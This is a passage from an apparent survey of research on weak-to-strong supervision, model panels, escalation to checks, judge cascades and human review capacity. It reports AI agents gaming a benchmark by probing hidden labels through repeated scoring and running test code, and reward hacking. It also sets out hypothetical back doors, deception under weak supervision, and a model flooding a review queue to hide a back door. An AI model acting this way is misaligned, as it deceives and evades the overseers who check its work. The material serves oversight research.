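Here f is the student's probability for an answer, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The weight α rises during early training to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student gives it 80%, which rounds up to 1. With α at 0.75, the two terms together train the student towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, whereas training on the supervisor's probability alone would pull it down to 0.3.

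With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this change raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two were close in ability, it helped less or slightly hurt performance. It also reinforces the student's confident mistakes when the supervisor is right, so it works only if the student's confidence is a better guide than the supervisor's labels.

### Results since 2023

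*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later proved that, under certain assumptions, a student model outperforms its weaker teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also found that a poor teacher limits the student, and that training too long on the teacher's labels can make the student learn the teacher's errors.

Some of the best recent results come from choosing which of a weak model's labels to trust. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network uses a weak teacher's internal activations to predict whether each of the teacher's labels is correct, and the student trains only on the labels with high scores. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained this way did as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter that kept the labels the teacher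 was most confident about, but it stopped helping once the labels were about 70% to 80% accurate.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, using labels from a half-billion-parameter model. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

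One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, closely resembles weighted voting. It estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's own preference. Where the teacher is unreliable, the strong model's preference almost entirely determines the result.

Wen and colleagues also applied the agents' best method to mathematics and programming, and it worked on both. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's unaided judgements were much weaker. When they tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, results improved by only 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out what the larger model knew.

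The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test set. Some agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, working out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and running the code on the programming task to see whether it worked.

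Success on one dataset does not guarantee success on similar ones. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels from one set of human preferences and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as judgements of harmlessness. In one case, the student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 on another. In a second case, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 1,537% on the original dataset, but the net gain on a different harmlessness dataset was −0.39 points. A PGR that large can arise only when the teacher and the strong ceiling score almost the same, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

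Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels pulls the strong model towards features peculiar to one dataset. They added a penalty for moving the model's internal representations too far from their original state. When models trained on one helpfulness dataset were tested on another, the penalty raised their gain over the weak teacher from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Even with the penalty, one strong model still scored below its weak teacher on a new dataset.

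Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that some models quickly learn to get high rewards while writing reasoning that does not support their answers. These models memorise more than they learn, and do not improve on new problems. Training them on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning helped them improve on new problems, which suggests that success depends heavily on what the strong model learns before weak supervision starts.

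Operators are also limited in how well they can choose between weak supervisors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how useful it is for training, because a student may filter out some errors and absorb others. They construct two situations in which a pair of supervisors produces the same labels but the correct answers differ. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. An operator cannot work out which situation applies from any amount of unlabelled data, so some answers have to be checked independently. Li and Cai show that the number needed can be small if the operator knows enough about how the supervisors were trained.

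### Giving the most influence to the most capable model

The main objection to following the stronger model is that its mistakes may be deliberate, and weighting by ability gives the most influence to the model that could do the most harm. In the panel of A and three 70% models, the other three can never outvote A, even together. Suppose A plants a back door in one of every thousand programs it would otherwise have written correctly. If overseers find every one and count it as an error, A's accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9% and its weight from 2.94 to 2.92; if they find none, its weight doesn't change. Consensus sampling would block nearly all of these programs if enough of the other models were safe.

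A model's good record on questions that people can check may also be weak evidence of how it answers questions they can't. It could answer test questions honestly and behave differently where it expects no one to notice. Even a model with no such plan may be much better at mathematics than at predicting what people would approve of. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, weak supervision worked worst for reward modeling, the task most closely tied to alignment, which gives some reason for concern.

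*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) offers more direct evidence. It trained strong models towards conflicting goals under weak supervision and examined where their behaviour got worse. As the strong models became more capable, a larger share of the damage occurred on questions that they understood and their supervisors did not. The paper calls this deception and finds more of it when the gap in ability is wider. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because weak labels give the least guidance on questions the supervisor doesn't understand, but the supervisor would have trouble seeing the damage in either case.

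Supporters of weak-to-strong training reply that the supervisor does not have to understand everything the strong model does. Burns and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows". For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked. If so, even flawed human labels might be enough to train a reward model or safety classifier with better judgment than the people who supplied the labels. Developers could then use it to train and check the strongest models. On this view, following a stronger model and making it safe both depend on getting it to report what it knows.

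The paper also suggests crossing large gaps between supervisor and student in small steps, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. This improved results on chess puzzles but not for reward models. Reward models did improve when the student was first trained to predict the text of the responses, without any preference labels. Combining this with stopping training at the best moment raised PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a supervisor of superhuman models would not have.

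Burns and colleagues acknowledge two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, their student models had not learned to imitate small language models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes. Second, their student models had read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well. Superhuman knowledge may never appear in such text, which could make it harder to draw out.

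When nobody can supply correct labels, Burns and colleagues propose looking for other signs that a model is reporting what it knows, such as consistency across different versions of a question. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found, with a PGR of 0.93, uses such a test. It shows the student two responses in both orders and rewards it for preferring the same one each time. This catches a model that is guessing or that favours whichever response comes first, but a model that deliberately preferred harmful responses would pass if it chose them in both orders.

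## The case for sending lone answers to another check

An overseer learns nothing more about a lone answer by discarding it, or by releasing it because it came from the strongest model. People who favour escalation think the disagreement should prompt more work. If one model answers 84 and two answer 72, someone who spends an hour on the special case that separates the two counts may be able to settle which is right. What they learn in that hour depends on whether the overseer asks a trusted person for a new answer or asks for a check of the existing one.

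### Asking for help when models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that copies a person, the demonstrator. It acts in a world that nobody can reset after a mistake, so it can't learn by trying everything. It keeps a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts her choices well. At each step it does the following:

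1. Rank the candidates by weight, and shortlist each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The operator sets α, a small number.
2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any shortlisted candidate gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

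Narang and colleagues' minimum rule never requests help, because it scales these lowest values up until they add to 1. If three shortlisted candidates had the same probabilities as models A, B and C in the counting problem, the rule would return the answer 72 about 63% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' learner would return 72 only 20% of the time and request help 68% of the time.

Their proofs assume that one candidate describes the demonstrator exactly. Write w for that candidate's starting weight and |A| for the number of possible actions. Then:

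- The true candidate stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The learner asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).
- If the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the true candidate stays on the shortlist, events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the learner. This limit tightens very slowly as the event gets rarer.

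The operator has to set α well below w to keep the true candidate on the shortlist, so the limit on how many times the system asks grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this growth a weakness.

In the example used to illustrate the method, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The learner considers 531,441 candidate models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client quit. On about five steps in eight, no client needed a recommendation and all the candidates agreed on doing nothing. When a client did need one, the learner asked about 4% of the time. The proven limit on requests for help is far higher than the number the learner made, at about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example if all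 candidates start with equal weight.

This example assumed that the true candidate was in the set, which is hard to ensure when the candidates are models of a real person. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, objects that even by a deliberately low estimate, it would take 10¹⁰⁰ candidates to include an exact model of a human brain. Cohen and colleagues accept that the assumption is infeasible in many settings.

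### How many questions the learner has to ask

Michael Cohen presented the work in February 2021 in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, as a way to limit the damage from malign hypotheses. These are candidate models that predict the demonstrator well until a moment when a wrong prediction would be catastrophic. One commenter replied with a hard case that has N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions:

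- On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, every bad hypothesis recommends the same catastrophic action.
- On each of the other decisions, one bad hypothesis warns that the correct action would be catastrophic, and all the rest recommend it.

On each of the N decisions, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The correct hypothesis is the exception on the dangerous decision, and a bad one is the exception on every other decision. The learner sees the same split each time, so it has to ask about all N decisions. If the hypotheses start with equal weight w, N is 1/w. The commenter thought that w for an accurate model of a person was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make the number of questions impossibly large.

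Cohen agreed that the learner could do no better in this case, and added that the paper's limit was worse still. But he found the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. He argued that most wrong hypotheses would fail quickly, because a single paragraph of his reply would rule out at least half of those that start with more weight than the truth. If each observation removes a constant fraction of these hypotheses, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

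In another comment, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that asks fewer questions when malign hypotheses are rare. It covers choices between two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that predict with certainty. The operator has to know that the correct hypothesis has a starting weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. After dropping every hypothesis lighter than δ, the learner repeats these steps:

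1. Add up the starting weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and of those that predict 1.
2. If one side leads by more than ε, or the other side is empty, output the leading side's prediction.
3. Otherwise ask the user, and drop every hypothesis that predicted wrongly.

Malign hypotheses alone can't create a lead larger than ε, so when one side leads by more than that, the remaining hypotheses would have led to the same choice. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner queries only when the two sides are nearly equal. Each answer then removes about half the weight, so there can be roughly log(1/ε) of these queries. After that, only about ε of weight survives and each query removes at least δ, so there can be about ε/δ more. The total is O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ). With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, that is about 10 queries plus 1,000. In the hard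 case, malign hypotheses hold almost all the weight, so ε/δ is about N again and the rule doesn't reduce the number of queries.

A respondent accepted this analysis for people who behave deterministically, but thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy's rule can also ignore a correct lone answer, because a correct hypothesis that disagrees with all the others is overruled, without a question being asked, if the others outweigh it by more than ε. The rule relies on the assumption that the result is still safe, but a safe result isn't necessarily the best available.

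In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a different model to study how much an agent needs to ask for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. Small risks accumulate, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

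The result improves if the agent can apply advice from one situation to similar ones and the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. Over time, the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor a question and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

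### Asking for an answer and asking for a check

Cohen and colleagues' demonstrator chooses an action without looking at what the learner would have done, and the learner takes it. Plaut and colleagues use a mentor in the same way and score the agent by how close it comes to the mentor's performance. This approach suits a surgical robot that should act as a surgeon would. But in the counting problem, if the human expert made the same mistake as models B and C, the expert's 72 would replace A's correct 84.

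A check tests whether the lone answer is correct instead of replacing it. The expert who would have answered 72 unaided may still accept 84 after reading A's proof. So escalation can release answers better than any the overseer could produce, as long as the overseer can tell good answers from bad.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a second model, the verifier, reads a first model's reasoning on a multiple-choice science question. It can accept the reasoning, reject it or challenge the one claim that looks most doubtful. Its instructions are to judge the quality of the reasoning and avoid unnecessary challenges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses this procedure and selects an answer if the verifier accepts it without revision. It also argues that a checker's average accuracy is not enough, because a model arguing for a false claim could look for cases in which the checker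 is systematically wrong. The paper therefore requires a limit on the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever strategy the other model uses. Two of its tests instruct the first model to defend a wrong answer.

Oversight could also check only the steps on which the solutions disagree. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compares several written solutions to one problem and finds pairs of claims that conflict, such as two values for the same quantity. It writes a question about each conflict. A verifier answers the question using the original problem, then compares both claims with its answer. The verifier doesn't see the final answers or the vote count, so it can't simply follow the majority. Its ruling counts only if it supports one claim and gives concrete reasons against the other.

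This could recover 84 if the solutions visibly disagree about the special case. But the method checks at most three conflicts and returns the majority answer if it finds no valid conflict. A proof that takes a completely different route may not address any claim the others make, which would leave no conflict to check. The most original lone answers could be the hardest for this method to recover.

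### Routing answers to suitable checks

Checking everything with the best available judge is expensive, so some systems start with a cheap judge and escalate only the cases where its confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes such a cascade of three language models, each of which compares two responses and predicts which one most people would prefer. If the cheapest judge's confidence is above a threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

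Judges tend to be overconfident, so Jung and colleagues run each one five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and use the average of the resulting probabilities as its confidence. The average is low when the five runs disagree. For GPT-4-turbo on one dataset, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095.

They then set the thresholds using several hundred cases that people have already judged. They start with a very strict threshold and loosen it step by step as long as a statistical upper limit on the error rate stays below the operator's target. Suppose the target is 10% and 200 cases pass the current threshold. At 90% confidence, 12 errors among those cases would be acceptable but 15 would be too many. Although 15 errors in 200 is only 7.5%, a judge with a true error rate above 10% could easily make that few by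 luck.

For a target of 90% agreement with people on which of two summaries is better, they report these results over 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Share of cases judged | Share of runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 abstains below 90% stated confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cascade with the same uncalibrated threshold | 64.6% | 0% |
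| Cascade with calibrated thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The two cheaper judges decided more than half of the cases that the calibrated cascade judged. On conversations with chatbots, where the target was 80%, the cascade judged 79.1% of cases, and the cheaper judges decided 88.1% of those. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) later improved the confidence measure by training a separate estimator for it. With this change, more runs of the same cascade met their targets on each of the four datasets tested.

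The calibrated cascade left 44% of the summary comparisons undecided. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, argue that abstaining at this point gives up on cases that more evidence could settle. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and judges again using the results. If it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the case for a person. With one judge and a permitted error rate of 20%, about 45% of verdicts on a trivia dataset needed no search. Searching let the system judge substantially more cases within the same error limit.

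For lone answers, the choice of check matters at least as much as the judge's confidence. A web search can help with a forgotten fact, but it is unlikely to turn up the answer to a new problem. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* is about agreement with people, so it gives little assurance about an answer that most people would get wrong.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) makes deciding when answers need another check the main job of a panel. When support for an answer is weak or the vote is unstable, the panel should decline to pick a winner, keep all the candidates, and pass each important claim to a suitable check. For a proposed database change, for example, a parser can check that the commands are valid, and a test run can check that existing rows survive. Checking whether someone can safely undo the change while other users are writing to the database may require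 an expert review or an experiment. A vote would merge all these questions into one, and five agents can easily agree on a command option that does not exist. Jarmak presents this as a design recommendation and notes that rules for when a panel should abstain remain unsettled for open-ended tasks and for judges that share errors.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gives an example of a model failing at a job better suited to a simpler check. A small model voted five times on a software submission and accepted it by three to two, although the submission contained no code changes and the official record showed that a required test had failed. The votes in favour cited only the line about tests that passed. The paper recommends having an automatic rule act on such decisive evidence first, then having models review whatever the rule can't settle.

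### Comparing the three responses by expected value

Let p be the chance that a lone answer is good, B the benefit of releasing a good answer, and H the harm of releasing a bad one. A check costs c, passes a share g of good answers, and has a false acceptance rate of f. The expected values are:

- discard: 0, if the filter then abstains
- release: p × B − (1 − p) × H
- escalate: p × g × B − (1 − p) × f × H − c

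Suppose a lone answer has a 30% chance of being good. Releasing a good answer brings a benefit of 100, releasing a bad one does 1,000 in harm, and a check costs 5. The check passes 90% of good answers and a fraction f of bad ones. Releasing the answer unchecked is worth 30 − 700 = −670 on average, and discarding it is worth 0. Checking it first, and releasing it only if it passes, is worth 27 − 700f − 5, which is 15 if f is 1% and −13 if f is 5%. Checking is better than discarding only if f is below about 3.1% (22 ÷ 700).

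The best response also depends on how often lone answers are good:

| Chance that the answer is good | Discard | Release | Escalate, f = 1% | Escalate, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −890 | −5 | −41 |
| 30% | 0 | −670 | 15 | −13 |
| 78% | 0 | −142 | 63 | 54 |
| 99% | 0 | 89 | 84 | 84 |

The 78% row uses the figure for A's lone answers in the earlier two-option example. Even at 78%, releasing these answers unchecked loses value, because a bad answer does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, escalation is the best response when the chance that the answer is good is between 15% and 98.5%. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, the lower limit rises to about 39%.

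The case for discarding lone answers is stronger when the possible harm is much greater. In the 30% example, if a bad answer does 1,000,000 units of harm, the break-even false acceptance rate falls to about one in 32,000. If it does only 100, a check can accept up to 31% of bad answers and still be worth using. Some current judges exceed even that limit. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b accepted 95.2% of valid proofs and 61.3% of invalid ones. With those rates, escalation would be worth −19 at a harm of 100 and −406 at a harm of 1,000.

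A judge with a guaranteed limit on its overall error rate can still accept too many bad answers. If 70% of lone answers are bad, a judge that is wrong about 10% of them could be accepting 14% of the bad ones. Small tests also leave the false acceptance rate uncertain. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, two models each accepted work against decisive evidence once in 137 cases. Even if all 137 cases had been bad submissions, the true rate could be as high as 4%. To show with 95% confidence that a check's false acceptance rate is below 3.1%, an operator needs to test it on about 94 known bad outputs, and it has to catch every one.

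Those outputs also have to resemble the bad answers that the check will receive. Suppose a check misses 1% of honest mistakes but half of all planted back doors, and a tenth of bad answers contain a back door. Its false acceptance rate is then 5.9%, and escalation in the 30% example is worth −19. Testing the check only on honest mistakes would have given a value of 15 for escalation.

A second check can help if it makes mistakes on different answers from the first. Suppose each check passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and each use of a check subtracts 5 from the value. If their errors are independent and the second check sees only what the first accepts, 0.25% of bad answers get past both, and adding the second check raises the value from −13 to 16. If both checks make exactly the same errors, adding the second lowers the value to about −15, because running it subtracts value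 without catching any more bad answers.

### When there are more answers than reviewers can check

These calculations treat each lone answer separately. In practice, the answers that need a person's judgement compete for the same few people. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models the backlog of escalated cases with a simple formula:

backlog today = max(0, backlog yesterday + new cases − cases resolved).

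If 60 cases arrive each day and reviewers can resolve 50, the backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches 300 after a month. Backlogs like this can easily form. In *READY or Not* (2026), two kinds of routing rule for business agents sent an average of 48.9% and 53.0% of cases to human review. Jarmak notes that a monitor wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless actions still produces 10,000 false alarms for every million of them.

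Tired reviewers are also less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. Sending every action to this reviewer let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them, because the reviewer was already tired when some of the dangerous actions arrived. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people. But at the assumed rate, two reviews past the limit would be enough to make further escalation worse than discarding in the example with a 3.1% break-even point.

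*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and tracking how long cases wait in the queue and how long reviewers spend on each one. When the load passes the limit, the operator should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends slipping known bad outputs into the queue to measure the false acceptance rate under real working conditions. A test with rested reviewers and plenty of time would understate that rate.

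Reviewers who can check only a limited number of cases also need a way to prioritise them. Jarmak suggests weighing how serious and how reversible the consequences are, how new the situation is, how good the evidence is, and whether a qualified person is available. She cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on detecting covert misbehaviour by AI agents. At a false alarm rate of 1%, sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more misbehaviour than spreading the same kind of oversight over every case.

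An adversary can flood the review queue to hide a harmful answer. Suppose three models answer 1,000 questions a day and normally produce 50 lone answers, which reviewers can handle. A malicious model could answer every question differently from the other two and send 1,000 cases to the queue, with one back door among them. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time under a policy that escalated most routine actions. A policy that escalated about a quarter of them began to fail only when the attacker added roughly 100 harmless actions.

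The damage from flooding depends on what happens to the cases reviewers don't reach. If the system discards them, the attacker can block good answers but can't get a back door released without a proper check. If reviewers rush to clear the backlog, or the system releases whatever has waited too long, the attacker gains a way past the check. An operator could also give each model its own daily quota of escalations, so that a model that floods the queue crowds out only its own answers.

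Some decisions can't wait for a reviewer, and discarding the answer is no safer. Demski considers this the most serious problem with asking for help when hypotheses disagree. Malign hypotheses can't control what the system does unless a good one agrees, but they can choose when to disagree, and so when the system stops to ask. One could make a self-driving car ask for guidance while manoeuvring to avoid a crash. It could also wait until the person on duty is likely to give poor feedback, or use the timing of the questions to influence events outside the system.

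## How often the lone answer is right, and whether a panel can pick it out

Whether to discard, release or escalate a lone answer depends heavily on how likely it is to be right. Few experiments measure this directly. In one that does, He and colleagues put 1,754 questions from six public benchmarks to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models still split two to one on 686 questions after debating them, and the lone model was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%.

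How often the lone answer was right varied widely with the type of question. The rate was 14% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, about 21% on school mathematics, and 47% on commonsense questions. Some of these figures rest on few cases. On one set of school science questions, the lone model was right 14 times out of 33, which is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 59%. The debate also affected which models counted as disagreeing, because a model that switched to the other two models' answer no longer held a lone answer. The rate could differ for models that answer separately, or for a panel with one much stronger member, since all three models here were among their developers' cheaper ones.

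### From an oracle gap to a probability

Researchers more often report a panel's oracle gap. When three models vote, two correct models always win, so the vote misses an available correct answer only when a single model gives it. Leaving aside questions on which all three models differ, this means that

oracle gap = share of questions that split two to one × chance that the lone answer is right.

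In the experiment by He and colleagues, the panel split on 39.1% of questions and the lone answer was right on 25.5% of those, which gives a gap of 10.0 points. The gap would be the same if the panel split on 20% of questions and the lone answer was right half the time, or if it split on 50% and the lone answer was right 20% of the time. An overseer therefore can't judge from the gap alone how far to trust a particular lone answer.

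The chance also depends on which model stands alone and on how often the others make the same mistake. Suppose Model A is right on 95% of four-option questions and Models B and C are each right on 70%. Whether one model errs on a question doesn't affect whether the others do. B and C then both err on 9% of questions. If each picks evenly among the three wrong options, their wrong answers match a third of the time. Suppose instead that some wrong options are so tempting that erring models choose the same one 87% of the time. Counting the cases in which B and C agree with each other and A differs gives this table:

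| Outcome, per 10,000 questions | Wrong answers match 33% of the time | Wrong answers match 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A is right, B and C give the same wrong answer | 285 | 744 |
| A is wrong, B and C are right | 245 | 245 |
| All are wrong, and A's wrong answer differs from B and C's | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that A's lone answer is right | 53% | 75% |

The first row is 0.95 × 0.09 × the matching rate, and the last row is the first divided by the sum of the first three. Each model is equally accurate in both columns. A's lone answers are more trustworthy in the second column only because B and C's agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

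The chance that a lone answer is right can't, in general, be calculated from each model's accuracy and the correlation between each pair of models, which are easy to measure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models these figures do not determine how often all of them fail together. Two panels of three models show that the same is true for lone answers. In both panels, each model is right on half of a set of two-option questions, and there is no correlation between any two models. In the first panel, the four equally likely outcomes are that all three are right, only A is right, only B is right, or only C is right, so every lone answer is right. In the second, they are that all three are wrong, only A is wrong, only B is wrong, or only C is wrong, so every lone answer is wrong.

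The operator therefore has to measure how often lone answers are right on questions with known answers. If the rate is around 25%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 290 lone answers. Collecting that many takes about 740 questions if 39% of them produce a lone answer.

### Measured gaps

Some large gaps come from panels of different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best single model answered 90.5% of the 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, and a vote among 15 models scored well below that. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested eight small models on four benchmarks and compared their coverage with the accuracy of always using the best model. Chen made the same comparison for 15 recent models.

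Others come from many samples of one model. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten identical copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's reasoning over three rounds, and vote. Copies that disagreed with the most common answer switched to it at rates of up to 85.5%. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) studied what happens to a correct answer when an operator repeatedly samples one model and takes the most common answer.

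| Group | Coverage | Accuracy of the rule | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | 98.4% | 84.3% (vote) | 14.1 points |
| 8 small models, general knowledge (Shihab and colleagues) | 91.3% | 60.7% (best single model) | 30.7 points |
| 15 models, harder general knowledge (Chen) | 97.0% | 85.0% (best single model) | 12.0 points |
| 10 copies of one model, largest gap found (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 53.0% | 20.7% (vote) | 32.3 points |
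| 1,024 samples of Llama 3 70B, mathematics (Li and Li) | 95.2% | about 60% (vote) | about 35 points |

Extra samples raised coverage but did not make the vote more accurate. With 16 samples of Llama 3 70B, coverage on the mathematics problems was 80.0%, and the vote already scored about 60%. In other experiments by Li and Li, also with 16 samples per question, between 2% and 46% of the runs that produced a correct answer ended with a wrong one. The correct answer usually appeared early enough to win, but later samples added more votes to a wrong answer.

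More than one model gave some of the correct answers behind these gaps. On the Colombian law questions, the vote missed 43 that at least one model had answered correctly. One to three models were right on 22 of these, and four or more on the other 21. An overseer who recovered only lone answers would close a fairly small part of that gap.

### How much of the gap is luck

Fifteen people who knew no law and guessed independently on four-option questions would achieve 98.7% coverage, because the chance that all of them miss a question is 0.75 to the power of 15, or 1.3%. The 15 language models achieved slightly less, 98.4%. The models differ from random guessers because they know a good deal of law and tend to make the same mistakes, but the comparison shows that 98.4% coverage proves little.

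Some of the rare correct answers in that benchmark do look like guesses. Its ten hardest questions include five that exactly one of the 15 models got right. One of the five depended on a document the models had not received, another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and a third had a self-contradictory answer option. A model could pick the right letter on such a question without a sound reason for choosing it.

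Removing the options from multiple-choice questions makes lucky guesses much harder. Chen put the same graduate-level science questions to a panel of models with and without the options. With the options, almost every question got a correct answer from at least one model, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 12.7% of the questions.

Luck in sampling can also raise coverage when neither model has any special skill. If two models each solve a problem half the time, one answer from each gives 75% coverage, 25 points more than either achieves alone. Two samples from the same model would give the same result.

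Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five versions of one vision-language model on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed. They sampled 16 answers from each version to each of 240 test problems, and counted a problem as solved by a version if at least two of that version's 16 answers were correct. Choosing the best version for each problem raised the share of problems solved by 11.3 percentage points over the best single version.

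To test this gap, they took all 80 answers to each problem and dealt them at random into five groups of 16, as if each group came from a different version. These groups differ only by chance, yet the average gap between choosing the best group for each problem and using the best one throughout was still 9.6 points. The remaining 1.7 points of the original gap were within the range expected by chance. In another test, they chose the best version for each problem using half of the answers and scored it on the other half, which reduced the gap to 2.0 points.

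Versions did specialise when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained them more strongly on different data, one on geometry problems and the other on a broader set of visual mathematics. The gap was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after shuffling, and chance almost never produced a gap that large. In simulations with 16 answers per version, however, the shuffling test missed a true gap of about 5 points half the time.

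Versions of one model probably differ less than models from different developers. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) supports this. It collected ten answers from each of nine models on 5,000 questions, and counted a model as right only if most of its ten answers were right. Coverage stayed close to the 82.7% measured with single answers, so most of that gap came from questions that some models could reliably answer and others could not. Evidence elsewhere is mixed. *VidRouteBench* (2026) found that 47% of the gap between video-generation systems persisted when the systems ran again with a different random seed. The same analysis, applied to twelve closed language models on a benchmark of judging responses, found almost no predictable specialisation.

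Even real specialisation is hard to use if nobody can tell which model will be right. A router is a program that reads a question and picks a model before any model has answered. Shihab and colleagues tested several kinds, and the best recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. After they corrected for the number of routers tried, the results were still consistent with none of them beating the best single model. Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to pick a model for each question. It always picked the model that was strongest overall. In *The Routing Plateau*, the best router reached 68.4%, about 14 points below coverage.

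These results are less informative about choosing between answers that already exist. No router can predict which of two equally able models will happen to find a proof today, but a proof found by luck is still correct, and a reader may be able to verify it. A correct guess on a multiple-choice question, however, often comes with no text that would distinguish it from a wrong guess.

### What agreement is worth when models share mistakes

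An overseer should give more weight to a majority's disagreement with a lone answer when the majority's members are more independent of each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the independence of nine models from seven developers. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

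The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes, allowing for some pairs being harder than others, and this panel would have scored about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the real panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%.

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

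effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ).

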